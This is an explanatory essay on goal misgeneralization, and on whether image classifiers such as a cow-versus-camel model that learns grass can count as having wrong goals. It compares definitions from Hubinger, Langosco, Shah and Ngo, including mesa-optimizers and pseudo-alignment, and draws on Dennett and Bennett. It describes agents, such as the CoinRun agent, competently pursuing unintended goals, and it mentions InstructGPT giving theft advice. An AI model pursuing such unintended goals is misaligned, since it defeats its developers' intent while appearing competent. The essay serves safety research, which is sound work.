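# Goal misgeneralization in classifiers and other models that are not agents

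## What it means for a classifier to learn grass instead of cow

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning model stays competent when conditions change, but its behaviour serves a goal its designers did not intend. The term comes from research on AI safety, and most of the standard examples are agents, which are programs that take a series of actions in a game or simulated world. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using simple video games. They took the name from Rohin Shah, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, after calling it "objective robustness failure" in an earlier version of their work.

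Many models, such as image classifiers, are not agents. An image classifier only assigns a photo one label from a fixed set. Like agents, classifiers can do well in training for the wrong reason and fail later. Engineers studied this failure as "dataset bias" or "shortcut learning" before anyone talked about goal misgeneralization, and researchers disagree about whether the two are the same failure.

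### Training and testing a classifier

To make a classifier, engineers collect example photos, label each one correctly, and choose a model with many adjustable values, called parameters. In each round of training, the model labels a batch of photos, a formula called the loss measures how far those labels are from the right ones, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. After many rounds, the parameters define a decision rule, which is a fixed mapping from photos to labels. Engineers supply the examples and the loss but don't write the rule themselves, and any rule with a low enough loss counts as a success.

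Before training starts, engineers usually set aside a random part of the photos as a test set. A model that has only memorized its training photos will do badly on photos it has not seen, so a good test score rules out memorization. It rules out much less than people tend to assume, because a random split draws the test photos from the same distribution as the training photos. The same process produced both sets, so they share the same patterns and accidents.

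*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a toy task in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three also solve a test set made in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, the network did no better than random guessing, because it had learned position.

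### Cows on grass, camels on sand

The usual example is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) about a classifier that must tell cows from camels. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the engineers have 500 photos of cows, all on grass, and 500 photos of camels, all on sand. Training might produce a shape rule, which answers "cow" or "camel" based on the animal's outline, or a background rule, which answers "cow" if the ground is green and "camel" if it is beige. The engineers then try both rules on 100 photos of cows on beaches.

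| Photos | Shape rule | Background rule | Tossing a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training photos | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| New photos of cows on grass and camels on sand | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| 100 cows on beaches | 100% | 0% | about 50% |

The beach photos are out of distribution, meaning that they differ systematically from the training photos. Such a change is called a distribution shift. The example is invented, but real models make similar errors. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial recognition service that found a cow on an alpine pasture but missed cows by the sea. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) cites the reverse error, in which models label an empty green field "ox".

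Grass here is a spurious feature, a property that goes with the label in training but not in general. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. They also suggest a way to detect one, which is to check whether it varies between settings. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another, the link between grass and the label "cow" varies, while the link between a cow's shape and the label does not. Engineers commonly lose this evidence when they pool and shuffle all their photos. The example above never contained such evidence, because every cow stood on grass.

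The example also helps define underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well but differ elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define the term for the whole procedure that turns data into a model. The procedure is underspecified if it could return many different rules with about equally low average loss on photos from the training distribution. If it uses only this loss to choose among them, the choice is arbitrary with respect to everything else, including how they classify cows on beaches. The choice can depend even on the random seed, the number that fixes the model's starting parameters and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues found that trained models differing only in such details scored alike on ordinary tests but diverged on harder ones.

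D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, a second problem that looks similar from outside. Suppose fog hides the animal but not the ground in 50 of the 1,000 photos. The shape rule has to guess on those 50 and scores about 97.5%, while a rule that uses the ground when the animal is hidden scores 100%. The spurious feature now improves the score on the training distribution, so a procedure that optimizes that score will favor using it. Without the fog, the shape rule already scores 100%, and the only problem is that the background rule does too.

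Nothing in the thousand photos shows that the shape rule is the right one. If the engineers had wanted to sort landscapes, and had used "cow" and "camel" as code names for pasture and desert, the background rule would be correct and the shape rule would be the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues likewise write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often have firm expectations about it.

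### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case of goal misgeneralization has the same structure, with an agent in place of the classifier. CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and an algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Training used 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right end, next to a wall.

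The agent learned to finish levels reliably. When the researchers then placed the coin at random spots, the agent still dodged the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward, just as the shape rule and the background rule had earned the same score. The reward contained no mistake, since the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses in its retelling.

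"Go right" is a guess at what the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues tested it against an alternative, "go to the wall", by making the end wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. (The value function, a separate output of the same network that estimates future reward, had learned something different.) It is less clear how completely the agent ignored the coin. The researchers calculated how often a player that ignored the coin would run into it by accident, and their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than such a player would. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with their own agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. It earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible, which suggests that it picked up coins only by running into them.

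More varied training largely removes the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often at test time. The cow example suggests why so small a change can be enough. If the engineers swap 20 of the 1,000 photos for cows on beaches, the two rules no longer tie, because the background rule's accuracy drops to 98% while the shape rule's stays at 100%. However, it is hard to know in advance which 20 photos to add.

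Underspecification affects agents as well. In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went to the gem, favouring colour over shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces this result and reports that changing only the random seed can switch the preference from colour to shape.

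### Failing incapably and failing capably

An agent has a capability failure when it no longer does anything competently out of distribution. In CoinRun, for example, it might run into an enemy and die, or get stuck behind a crate, and reach neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts competently but pursues the wrong goal.

Shah and colleagues produced both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles skilfully but followed the new partner and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its own past rewards. It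 scored well below zero, whereas standing still or moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

Researchers fear goal misgeneralization more than capability failures mainly because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, a system that stays competent can use its competence to reach arbitrarily bad states, while one that has lost it can cause accidents. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent with one learned part that predicts the results of each action and another that scores them. Better predictions, the usual remedy, should reduce capability failures, but if the scoring part has a systematic bias, they also let the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong results.

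A low score alone is not enough to tell which failure has occurred, so careful researchers run further checks. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes two. The first is whether the agent still performs well in levels where the intended goal and the suspected substitute coincide. The second is whether it performs well on the substitute goal in levels where the two differ.

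The background rule passes both checks. It classifies cows on grass perfectly, and on the beach photos it correctly identifies the colour of the ground every time. Its score of 0 out of 100 is also worse than chance, like the sphere agent's negative reward, since a coin toss would have got about 50 right. By these measures the classifier has not broken down, but is consistently doing something the engineers did not want.

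### Wrong goal, wrong belief or plain error

The background rule's failure can be described in at least three ways. The classifier may have the wrong goal, which is to sort photos by background, and it does this very well. It may have the right goal, which is to name the animal, but a false belief that green ground always means a cow. Or the terms "goal" and "belief" may not apply, and the rule is just a function that gives wrong outputs for some inputs.

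The choice between the first two has a fairly clear meaning for the agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, because one part of the agent makes predictions and another scores results, and an engineer could replace either. But the background rule is a single mapping from pixels to labels, with no such division, and the descriptions "sorts by background" and "thinks that green means cow" predict the same label for every photo.

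One position is that only an agent acting over time can have a goal. Langosco and colleagues come close to this view. They grant that classifiers relying on unreliable features show a similar kind of "competent misgeneralization", but hold that failures of capability and of goal are hard to separate in such models. In reinforcement learning they can define capability, roughly, as an understanding of how the environment works and the goal, roughly, as the reward. Ngo and colleagues describe goals as favoured outcomes that a policy predicts and selects its behaviour to bring about, and a cow classifier does not act to bring about any outcome. There is also evidence that agents have something more stable than a list of responses. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach particular objects in mazes and then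 offered them pairs of objects in 276 combinations. They gave each object a single score for each agent, and in about 90% of held-out pairs the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The training did not require such orderly preferences. Brown and Young note that unpredictable behaviour out of distribution occurs across machine learning, but that reinforcement learning sometimes produces agents whose behaviour there remains coherent and directed at a goal.

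The opposing position is that any learned decision rule has an implicit objective. Shah and colleagues write that spurious correlations in image classification "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization", and their examples include a classifier that detected snow instead of wolves. A companion DeepMind article, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), states that the failure can occur with any learning system. On their account, a model has misgeneralized its goal if its behaviour in the new setting does some other task well, even if the model doesn't represent a goal or want anything. By that standard, the classifier's objective is to sort photos by background in the same sense that the CoinRun agent's objective is to go right, even though the agent takes hundreds of steps and the classifier takes only one.

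## What the definitions of goal misgeneralization say about classifiers

The cow classifier that learned the background rule labelled all 1,000 training photos correctly and all 100 photos of cows on beaches wrongly. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends largely on which definition is used. Four papers from 2019 to 2022 define goal misgeneralization or a closely related failure, and their definitions differ on what a model needs before it can have the wrong goal.

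### A goal as part of the machinery

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets the strictest condition for having a goal. It distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what its designers or its training optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. Every AI system has a purpose, but only an optimizer has a goal. An optimizer searches internally through a set of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly.

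A training algorithm is an optimizer in this sense, because it searches for parameter values that lower the loss. It may sometimes produce a model that is also an optimizer, such as a network that predicts the results of several plans and picks the best one. Hubinger and colleagues call such a model a mesa-optimizer, and the objective that guides its search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the training objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever the training algorithm found that happened to do well in training.

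Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure and cannot be determined from its inputs and outputs alone. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably holds water in a bottle but runs no optimization algorithm. Its designer did the optimizing, by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water. Similarly, training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but they are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization".

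The background rule fits this description. The training algorithm found this rule by searching, but the rule only checks the colour of the ground and returns a label. It does not compare plans or predict what will happen after it answers. It therefore has no mesa-objective that could be wrong, and its errors on the beach photos are an ordinary failure to generalize.

The conclusion that ordinary image classifiers are not optimizers is open to doubt for two reasons. First, the words "in general" leave room for exceptions, and Hubinger and colleagues write that optimization might in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system, which could include a large image classifier. Second, most classifiers finish by computing a score for each label and returning the label with the highest one. Under a literal reading of the definition, this is a search through possible outputs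 for one that scores high. Hubinger and colleagues presumably mean something more than picking the highest score, since they do not count ordinary image classifiers as optimizers, but their definition sets no minimum amount of search.

Hubinger and colleagues also define a much weaker notion, the behavioural objective, which is the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimize, regardless of what happens inside the system. More formally, it is what one would recover from perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Arguably everything has a behavioural objective, even a brick, because one can always write down an objective that awards 1 for doing exactly what the system does and 0 for anything else. They consider such an objective neither interesting nor useful to know.

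As with the bottle cap, we can always find some objective that the cow classifier optimizes, so finding one is not enough to show that the classifier has a goal. However, "match the label to the ground" is more informative than the bottle cap's objective. It is short, doesn't refer to the classifier, and predicts the classifier's answers on photos that nobody has tried yet. Hubinger and colleagues expect meaningful behavioural objectives mainly from systems that search, but they add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. The cow classifier seems to have a fairly meaningful objective without doing any search.

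"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the training objective on past data but not reliably elsewhere. Its example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent might go to the red objects. This is very similar to a classifier relying on grass in the background. But the term covers only systems that search internally, so it would not apply to an agent that headed for red objects by reflex, even if it took exactly the same route.

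By this standard, even the well-known agents are unproven cases of goal misgeneralization. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that the examples known by then conclusively showed only "behavioral or functional" goal misgeneralization, and that identifying goal misgeneralization reliably might require better tools for examining models' internals. It also mentions the opposite view, that a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever it represents internally.

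### A reward the agent appears to pursue

Langosco and colleagues drop the requirement of internal search. Their definition covers an agent trained by reinforcement learning to maximize some reward, which they call the intended objective. Goal misgeneralization occurs if some aspect of the environment then changes and the agent gets low reward because it continues to act capably but appears to optimize a different reward. They call this different reward the agent's behavioural objective, a term Hubinger and colleagues use in much the same way. A more formal version replaces "appears" with the requirement that the agent's actions be more likely if it is pursuing some reward than if it is a device that merely follows a fixed rule.

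Langosco and colleagues also list two prerequisites. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, and there must be a proxy, a substitute objective that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it later. The cow photos supply both the proxy and enough variety for the background rule to work on meadows and deserts that the classifier has never seen.

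The definition covers only reinforcement learning, so strictly speaking it does not apply to classifiers. One can try to extend it by treating classification as a one-step game in which the photo is the observation, the label is the action, and a correct label earns one point. Most of the definition then carries over easily. The classifier earns 0 out of 100 points on the beach photos, and it appears to optimize a different reward, which gives a point when the label matches the ground in the photo.

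The phrase "continues to act capably" is hard to apply to classifiers. For Langosco and colleagues, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works. In CoinRun, the agent must know what happens when it jumps or touches an enemy, and anyone watching can see it use this knowledge on its way to the wrong place. The cow classifier's label doesn't affect anything it sees next, including the next photo, so there are no workings of an environment for it to understand. "Capably" would have to mean something else, such as telling green from beige.

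Langosco and colleagues give adversarial examples as a harder case of the same problem. These are images with changes so small that people hardly notice them, but which make a classifier change its answer. One can see this as a breakdown of the classifier's abilities, which suggests a capability failure, or as competent use of patterns that do predict the label but that people do not perceive, which suggests something closer to a wrong goal. The cow classifier is an easier case because people can see the grass. Langosco and colleagues say only that capability failures and wrong goals are difficult to separate in such models.

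*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) also stays within reinforcement learning, but its formal setting is easier to apply to photos. It distinguishes two kinds of game level. In a "non-distinguishing" level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a "distinguishing" level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short on the true goal by at least a chosen margin. Goal misgeneralization is a particular risk when distinguishing levels are very rare in training, and a particular concern when they are common in deployment. A photo of a cow on grass is like a non-distinguishing level, and a photo of a cow on a beach is like a distinguishing one. All the photos in the beach set were of the distinguishing kind, but none of the 1,000 training photos were.

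The same paper says that goal misgeneralization is similar to shortcut learning in classifiers, but emphasizes shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. The distinction is useful for the paper's example of a mouse that learns to go to the corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. "Reach the corner" is a single reward function, but it requires a different route in every maze, so a mouse that pursues it must do more than repeat a fixed series of moves. The distinction nearly disappears for the cow classifier, because if the reward is one point for matching the ground, the only best policy is to match the ground.

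### Any function from inputs to outputs

Shah and colleagues (2022) wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system. They began with a function from inputs to outputs, which are labels for a classifier and actions for an agent. Training selects one function from a large family by its score on the training data. When different functions score equally well, as the shape rule and the background rule did, the model can misgeneralize.

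To say when such a failure involves a goal, they define two more terms. A model is capable of a task in some setting if brief tuning makes it good at the task there, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning could mean further training on a small amount of data, or a better prompt in the case of a language model. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already performs the corresponding task well, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if three things are true in the new setting:

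- The model has the capabilities needed to achieve the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require a model to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they consider it a capability failure when a model cannot do what its designers wanted, whatever else it does well.

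Two of the conditions are easy to check for the cow classifier. It named none of the 100 animals on the beach correctly, so its behaviour is not consistent with naming the animal. Its label matched the ground every time, so its behaviour is consistent with sorting photos by background.

The remaining condition is that the classifier could identify cows on beaches after brief tuning, and there is no evidence yet on whether it could. The two checks for goal misgeneralization that it passed measured its accuracy where both rules agree and its accuracy at sorting by background, so neither shows that it can recognize a cow's shape.

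Suppose the engineers train two networks that both follow the background rule and agree on the label for every photo. The first network also computes the animal's outline, perhaps because it had earlier learned to recognize thousands of other objects, but its final stage ignores the outline. The second computes only the average colour of the lower half of the photo. The engineers then tune both on 20 photos of cows on beaches and 20 of camels on grass. The first network would probably learn quickly to use the outline it already computes. The second would have to learn about shapes from scratch, so its earlier training would give it little or no advantage over a new network. By the definition of Shah and colleagues, the first network's failure on photos of cows on beaches is goal misgeneralization, and the second's is a capability failure.

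The definition does not require a model to represent a goal internally, and the original labels are enough to establish which task the model is performing. But the quick-tuning test depends on what else the network has learned, which can differ between two networks with identical behaviour. Shah and colleagues call their definition of capability provisional and give no number for how brief the tuning must be.

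A worked example in their appendix supports this reading. An assistant learns to book flights by watching a customer, Alice, choose from lists. It scores each flight on its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes stops most, then night flights, then high prices. In both training examples she picks a non-stop flight, so any scoring rule that penalizes stops heavily enough can reproduce her choices, even one that favours expensive night flights. The assistant learns such a rule and then books the worst flight on a new list.

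Shah and colleagues call the meaning of quick tuning here "a thorny question" and, for the sake of the example, allow anyone to change the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing flights as Alice would, because some setting of the weights does so, and its failure counts as goal misgeneralization. But it is not capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature that counts them. Similarly, the network that computes only average colour is not capable of recognizing cows. The assistant resembles a classifier in that it receives a list and returns one choice from it. But it searches the list with an explicit scoring rule, so under the definition of Hubinger and colleagues it looks more like an optimizer than the CoinRun agent does.

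Sometimes the needed capability is visible without tuning. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, researchers prompted the language model Gopher with ten sample dialogues about evaluating simple expressions. Each expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the model was supposed to ask the user for their values before answering. When the researchers gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked the user what 6 was. After the user replied, it gave the correct answer, 8. Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, so lack of ability does not explain why it failed to answer at once. The example involved no reinforcement learning.

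### Four image classifiers in an appendix

Shah and colleagues also list four image classifiers from earlier research as cases of goal misgeneralization. For each one they name the intended goal and the goal that the classifier supposedly pursued instead:

- A skin-lesion classifier was meant to detect tumours and detected rulers.
- An X-ray classifier was meant to detect pneumonia and detected which hospital had taken the image.
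- A classifier of faces was meant to detect criminals and detected smiles. (Shah and colleagues call this study controversial and do not endorse such research.)
- A classifier of dogs and wolves was meant to detect wolves and detected snow.

This is the most direct claim in the literature that the term covers models that are not agents. The claim is weakest on the paper's own capability condition. The definition requires the capabilities needed for the intended goal, which for the first classifier means recognizing malignant lesions in photos without rulers. For the agents and language models in the main part of the paper, the corresponding table lists specific skills, such as dodging monsters or performing arithmetic. For all four image classifiers it lists only "image feature detection", which every working image classifier can do to some extent. The appendix reports no attempt to tune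 any of the four classifiers to see how quickly it learns the intended task.

The face classifier probably fails this condition. If a face carries no information about whether its owner is a criminal, no amount of tuning can make a model good at detecting criminals from faces. The classifier's failure would then not be goal misgeneralization under Shah and colleagues' definition, even if the model detects smiles well.

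A second problem is that the goals the appendix attributes to the classifiers may not all meet an additional standard that Shah and colleagues set for their main examples. In the new setting, the model should come close to the best possible score on some task, and the task must be "non-trivial", which excludes objectives like the bottle cap's. The background rule meets this standard because it sorts the beach photos by ground without error. It is much less clear that the lesion classifier does. According to the appendix, it was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photo contained a ruler, which shows that rulers influenced it but not that it was good at detecting them.

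A classifier can respond strongly to rulers and still be far from a near-optimal ruler detector. Suppose it calls 80% of the photos with rulers malignant and 40% of the photos without, and half of the photos contain rulers. If one reads "malignant" as "ruler" and "benign" as "no ruler", the classifier is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same classifier might well be better at detecting tumours than rulers. The description of the X-ray classifier has the same weakness, because it also reports only a tendency, to predict pneumonia more often for hospitals with sicker patients. In the case of the smiles, the appendix cites critics who suspected a bias in the photos, but gives no measurement of how well the model tracked smiles.

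The wolf and husky classifier is the best of the four cases. As Shah and colleagues describe it, the classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow in the photo and "husky" if there was not, regardless of anything else, which makes it a near-optimal snow detector. The researchers who trained it had deliberately used only wolf photos that had snow in them, so the case is close to a real version of the cow example. As in that example, it is unclear whether the network could quickly have learned to tell the animals apart.

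One could defend the other cases by allowing mixed goals, as the paper does for one of its agents. This agent played a game in which it collected apples, avoided monsters and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes the monsters were often all destroyed, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, though less so than an agent that always preferred shields. Shah and colleagues place its goal in the middle of a spectrum, between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. The lesion classifier might likewise have a goal somewhere between detecting tumours and detecting rulers. This seems reasonable if the mixture is simple and predicts what the model will do with new photos. But with enough freedom to choose the mixture, one can describe any set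 of errors as success at some task, and the goal becomes as uninformative as the bottle cap's.

Shah and colleagues set the near-optimal standard for their main examples, and they write only that one can interpret each image classifier in this way. The appendix shows that the form of their definition has room for classifiers, but it does not show, and they do not claim, that these four satisfy it. They are similarly cautious about the language model InstructGPT, which gave advice on stealing from a grocery store. They call it only a "possible example", because the people who rated its answers in training may have preferred harmful answers of that kind.

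### High-level goals and later wordings

Ngo and colleagues define the term informally as a failure in which a policy competently advances a "high-level goal" other than the intended one. Their example comes from another game by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests and needed one key for each. The agent trained with more chests than keys, and when it was tested with more keys than chests, it collected many keys it could not use.

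Ngo and colleagues do not define "high-level", but the game suggests that a high-level goal describes what an agent's individual moves have in common, as "collect keys" does for moves that differ from maze to maze. The cow classifier gives one label per photo, so it has no series of moves that a goal could organize, and it makes no progress toward anything after it has answered. If "sort by background" counted as a high-level goal because it describes the network's many internal steps, then so would any accurate summary of what a function computes, including "add these two numbers" for a pocket calculator.

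When Ngo and colleagues analyse where wrong goals come from, they use "goal" in their stricter sense, to mean an outcome that the policy predicts and acts to bring about. The classifier's background rule involves no such outcome. But they trace their examples of goal misgeneralization to spurious correlations between rewards and features of the environment, and a spurious correlation also led the classifier to rely on grass. On their account, a classifier and an agent can fail from the same cause, though it is doubtful that the classifier's failure should also be called goal misgeneralization.

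Later authors have not agreed on the scope of the term. Brown and Young (2026) define it for agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of autonomous systems, applies it to "a learned policy" that achieves the intended objectives in training but pursues a different one in deployment. Other definitions mention neither agents nor policies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines it as an AI learning a goal that seems correct in training but turns out to be wrong in deployment, although the surrounding discussion is about how reward maximization might produce agents with bad goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has the broadest wording, under which a model "may draw incorrect general lessons from its training data", though its example is again the agent and the coin.

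The cow classifier drew an incorrect general lesson from its training data, but so did almost every model that fails out of distribution, including models that then do nothing useful. The broadest wording omits the condition that the model stays competent, which was the original reason for separating goal misgeneralization from other failures. The report gives its definition in a short box on how misalignment can arise. The same box describes misaligned models as having acquired goals that conflict with their developers' intentions, so the definition probably does not reflect a considered decision to include classifiers.

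Google DeepMind's position is harder to interpret. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as an AI system learning an unintended goal that is consistent with its training data. This wording does not exclude classifiers. However, the paper presents goal misgeneralization as a source of misalignment, a term it reserves for cases where a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. If the system does not know that its outputs will cause such harm, the paper calls the result a mistake, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

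A classifier that calls a cow a camel seems more like the power-grid AI than like a system that knows better. Yet *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* defines "knowing" very broadly in a footnote, to include cases where a model has learned an "instinctive" bias. A habit of labeling animals by the ground they stand on might count, particularly if the network also computes the animal's outline but doesn't use it. The paper is about highly capable general systems and harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole, so it has little reason to settle the case of a small image classifier.

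The table gives the verdict on the cow classifier under each of the main definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | Does the cow classifier qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues | Internal search guided by a represented objective | No |
| Langosco and colleagues | A reinforcement learning agent that stays capable but appears to optimize a different reward | Not covered, and "capable" is hard to translate |
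| Shah and colleagues | Good performance on an unintended task, and the capabilities needed for the intended one | Yes, if brief tuning would teach it to recognize cows on beaches |
| Ngo and colleagues | A policy that competently advances an unintended high-level goal | Doubtful |
| *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | An unintended goal that is consistent with the training data | Yes by the wording, but its errors are probably "mistakes" |
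| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Incorrect general lessons from the training data | Yes by the wording |

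## Arguments over whether a classifier can have a goal

The definitions conflict over the cow classifier largely because they rest on different ideas of what a goal is. Philosophers debated that question long before image classifiers existed, mostly by discussing thermostats, frogs and other simple systems. Several of their arguments apply to classifiers with little change, and AI safety researchers have rediscovered some of them in online discussions.

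### Whether "it wants to find grass" predicts anything new

The most permissive account of goals comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett in *True Believers* (1981), which describes three ways to predict what a system will do. One can work from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. One can assume that it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the set time. Or one can take what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. On his view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable by this third method in many situations.

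On this view, the cow classifier has the goal of sorting photos by ground, because treating it as wanting to do so lets us correctly predict its labels for all 1,000 training photos and all 100 beach photos.

Dennett anticipates part of the problem with attributing goals in this way. His example is a lectern, which behaves exactly as if it believed that it stood at the centre of the civilized world and wanted to stay there. We already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so attributing them gives us no new predictions. Saying that a classifier "wants to sort by ground" is more useful, because we can predict its labels for new photos. However, we can predict exactly the same labels by saying that it "responds to green ground with the label 'cow'". Adding that the classifier wants to find grass would help only if it could act on that desire, such as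 by turning the camera or choosing which photo to look at next.

The CoinRun agent differs from a classifier because the description "it is trying to go right" predicts its jumps and climbs in levels that nobody has seen yet. The description also fits the agent's behaviour when researchers made the end wall permeable and the agent ran through it. Describing the same behaviour as a list of separate responses would require an entry for every kind of obstacle.

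Dennett counts thermostats as intentional systems, though only as an extreme, degenerate case. If an engineer connects the same mechanism to a water tank, the state we called "believing the room is too cold" tracks a water level instead. That state was about temperature only because of what the device was attached to. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat eyes, ears, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel. With each addition, it becomes harder to find another setting in which the device would still work, and its states come to be about room temperature in a fuller sense. The cow classifier's connections to the world are as limited as the simple thermostat's, so its labels could just as well mean "pasture" and "desert".

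Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this approach but sets a stricter requirement, which he calls the unity condition. Explaining behaviour by wants and beliefs is legitimate only if it brings together episodes that otherwise have little in common. He describes an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of some chemical in the water. Because one kind of stimulus triggers one kind of movement, saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Such an explanation is legitimate for an animal that runs, climbs or swims in response to various smells and sounds, if all that unites these situations is that in each one it can do something to get food.

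The background rule fails this condition as plainly as the tentacles do. By Bennett's test, better recognition does not bring a classifier closer to having a goal. A network that recognizes cows from behind, in fog and in cartoons responds to pictures that share no simple pattern of pixels. But we can describe those inputs as "pictures of cows" without mentioning anything the classifier could get by answering, and it gives them all the same label.

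Dennett argues that describing a system in terms of goals can capture something real even when another description would also predict its behavior. Martians with a perfect knowledge of physics could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers without crediting the stockbroker with any beliefs, but they would miss the fact that countless other movements would have placed the same order. This argument supports attributing goals to people, and perhaps to the CoinRun agent. It gives little support for attributing one to the cow classifier, because "responds to green ground" already covers everything that its "cow" answers have in common.

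### Labels that answer to the photo

Even if the classifier has something like beliefs and desires, its errors may not be the kind that show a wrong goal. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, quote Elizabeth Anscombe's story about a man who shops with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief, like the record, should match the world, while a desire, like the list, calls for the world to match it.

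A classifier's label, like a record, is supposed to match the world. When the classifier labels a cow on a beach as a camel, nobody thinks the cow should change. If anything with this direction of fit is a belief, then the classifier has a false belief about the animal, and its mistake is not evidence of a wrong desire.

Sobel and Copp doubt that direction of fit can explain the difference between beliefs and desires. They examine the philosopher Michael Smith's version, in which a belief tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire tends to last and to move the person to change things. But an experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. And a fair-weather fan stops wanting a team to win once it starts losing, so this desire disappears in the way Smith's version expects of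 a belief. The account could also require that the person accept the perception as evidence, but accepting something as evidence is already a belief, so the account would define belief in terms of belief.

The classifier fits Smith's version badly for a simpler reason. It computes each label from the current photo and keeps nothing afterwards, so it has no lasting belief for a contrary perception to remove. Its parameters do last, but no photo changes them once training has stopped, and they don't lead the classifier to change the world, so by this test it has neither beliefs nor desires.

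The argument from direction of fit also takes for granted what the label should match. Saying that the label should match the photo doesn't settle whether it should match the animal or the ground in the photo.

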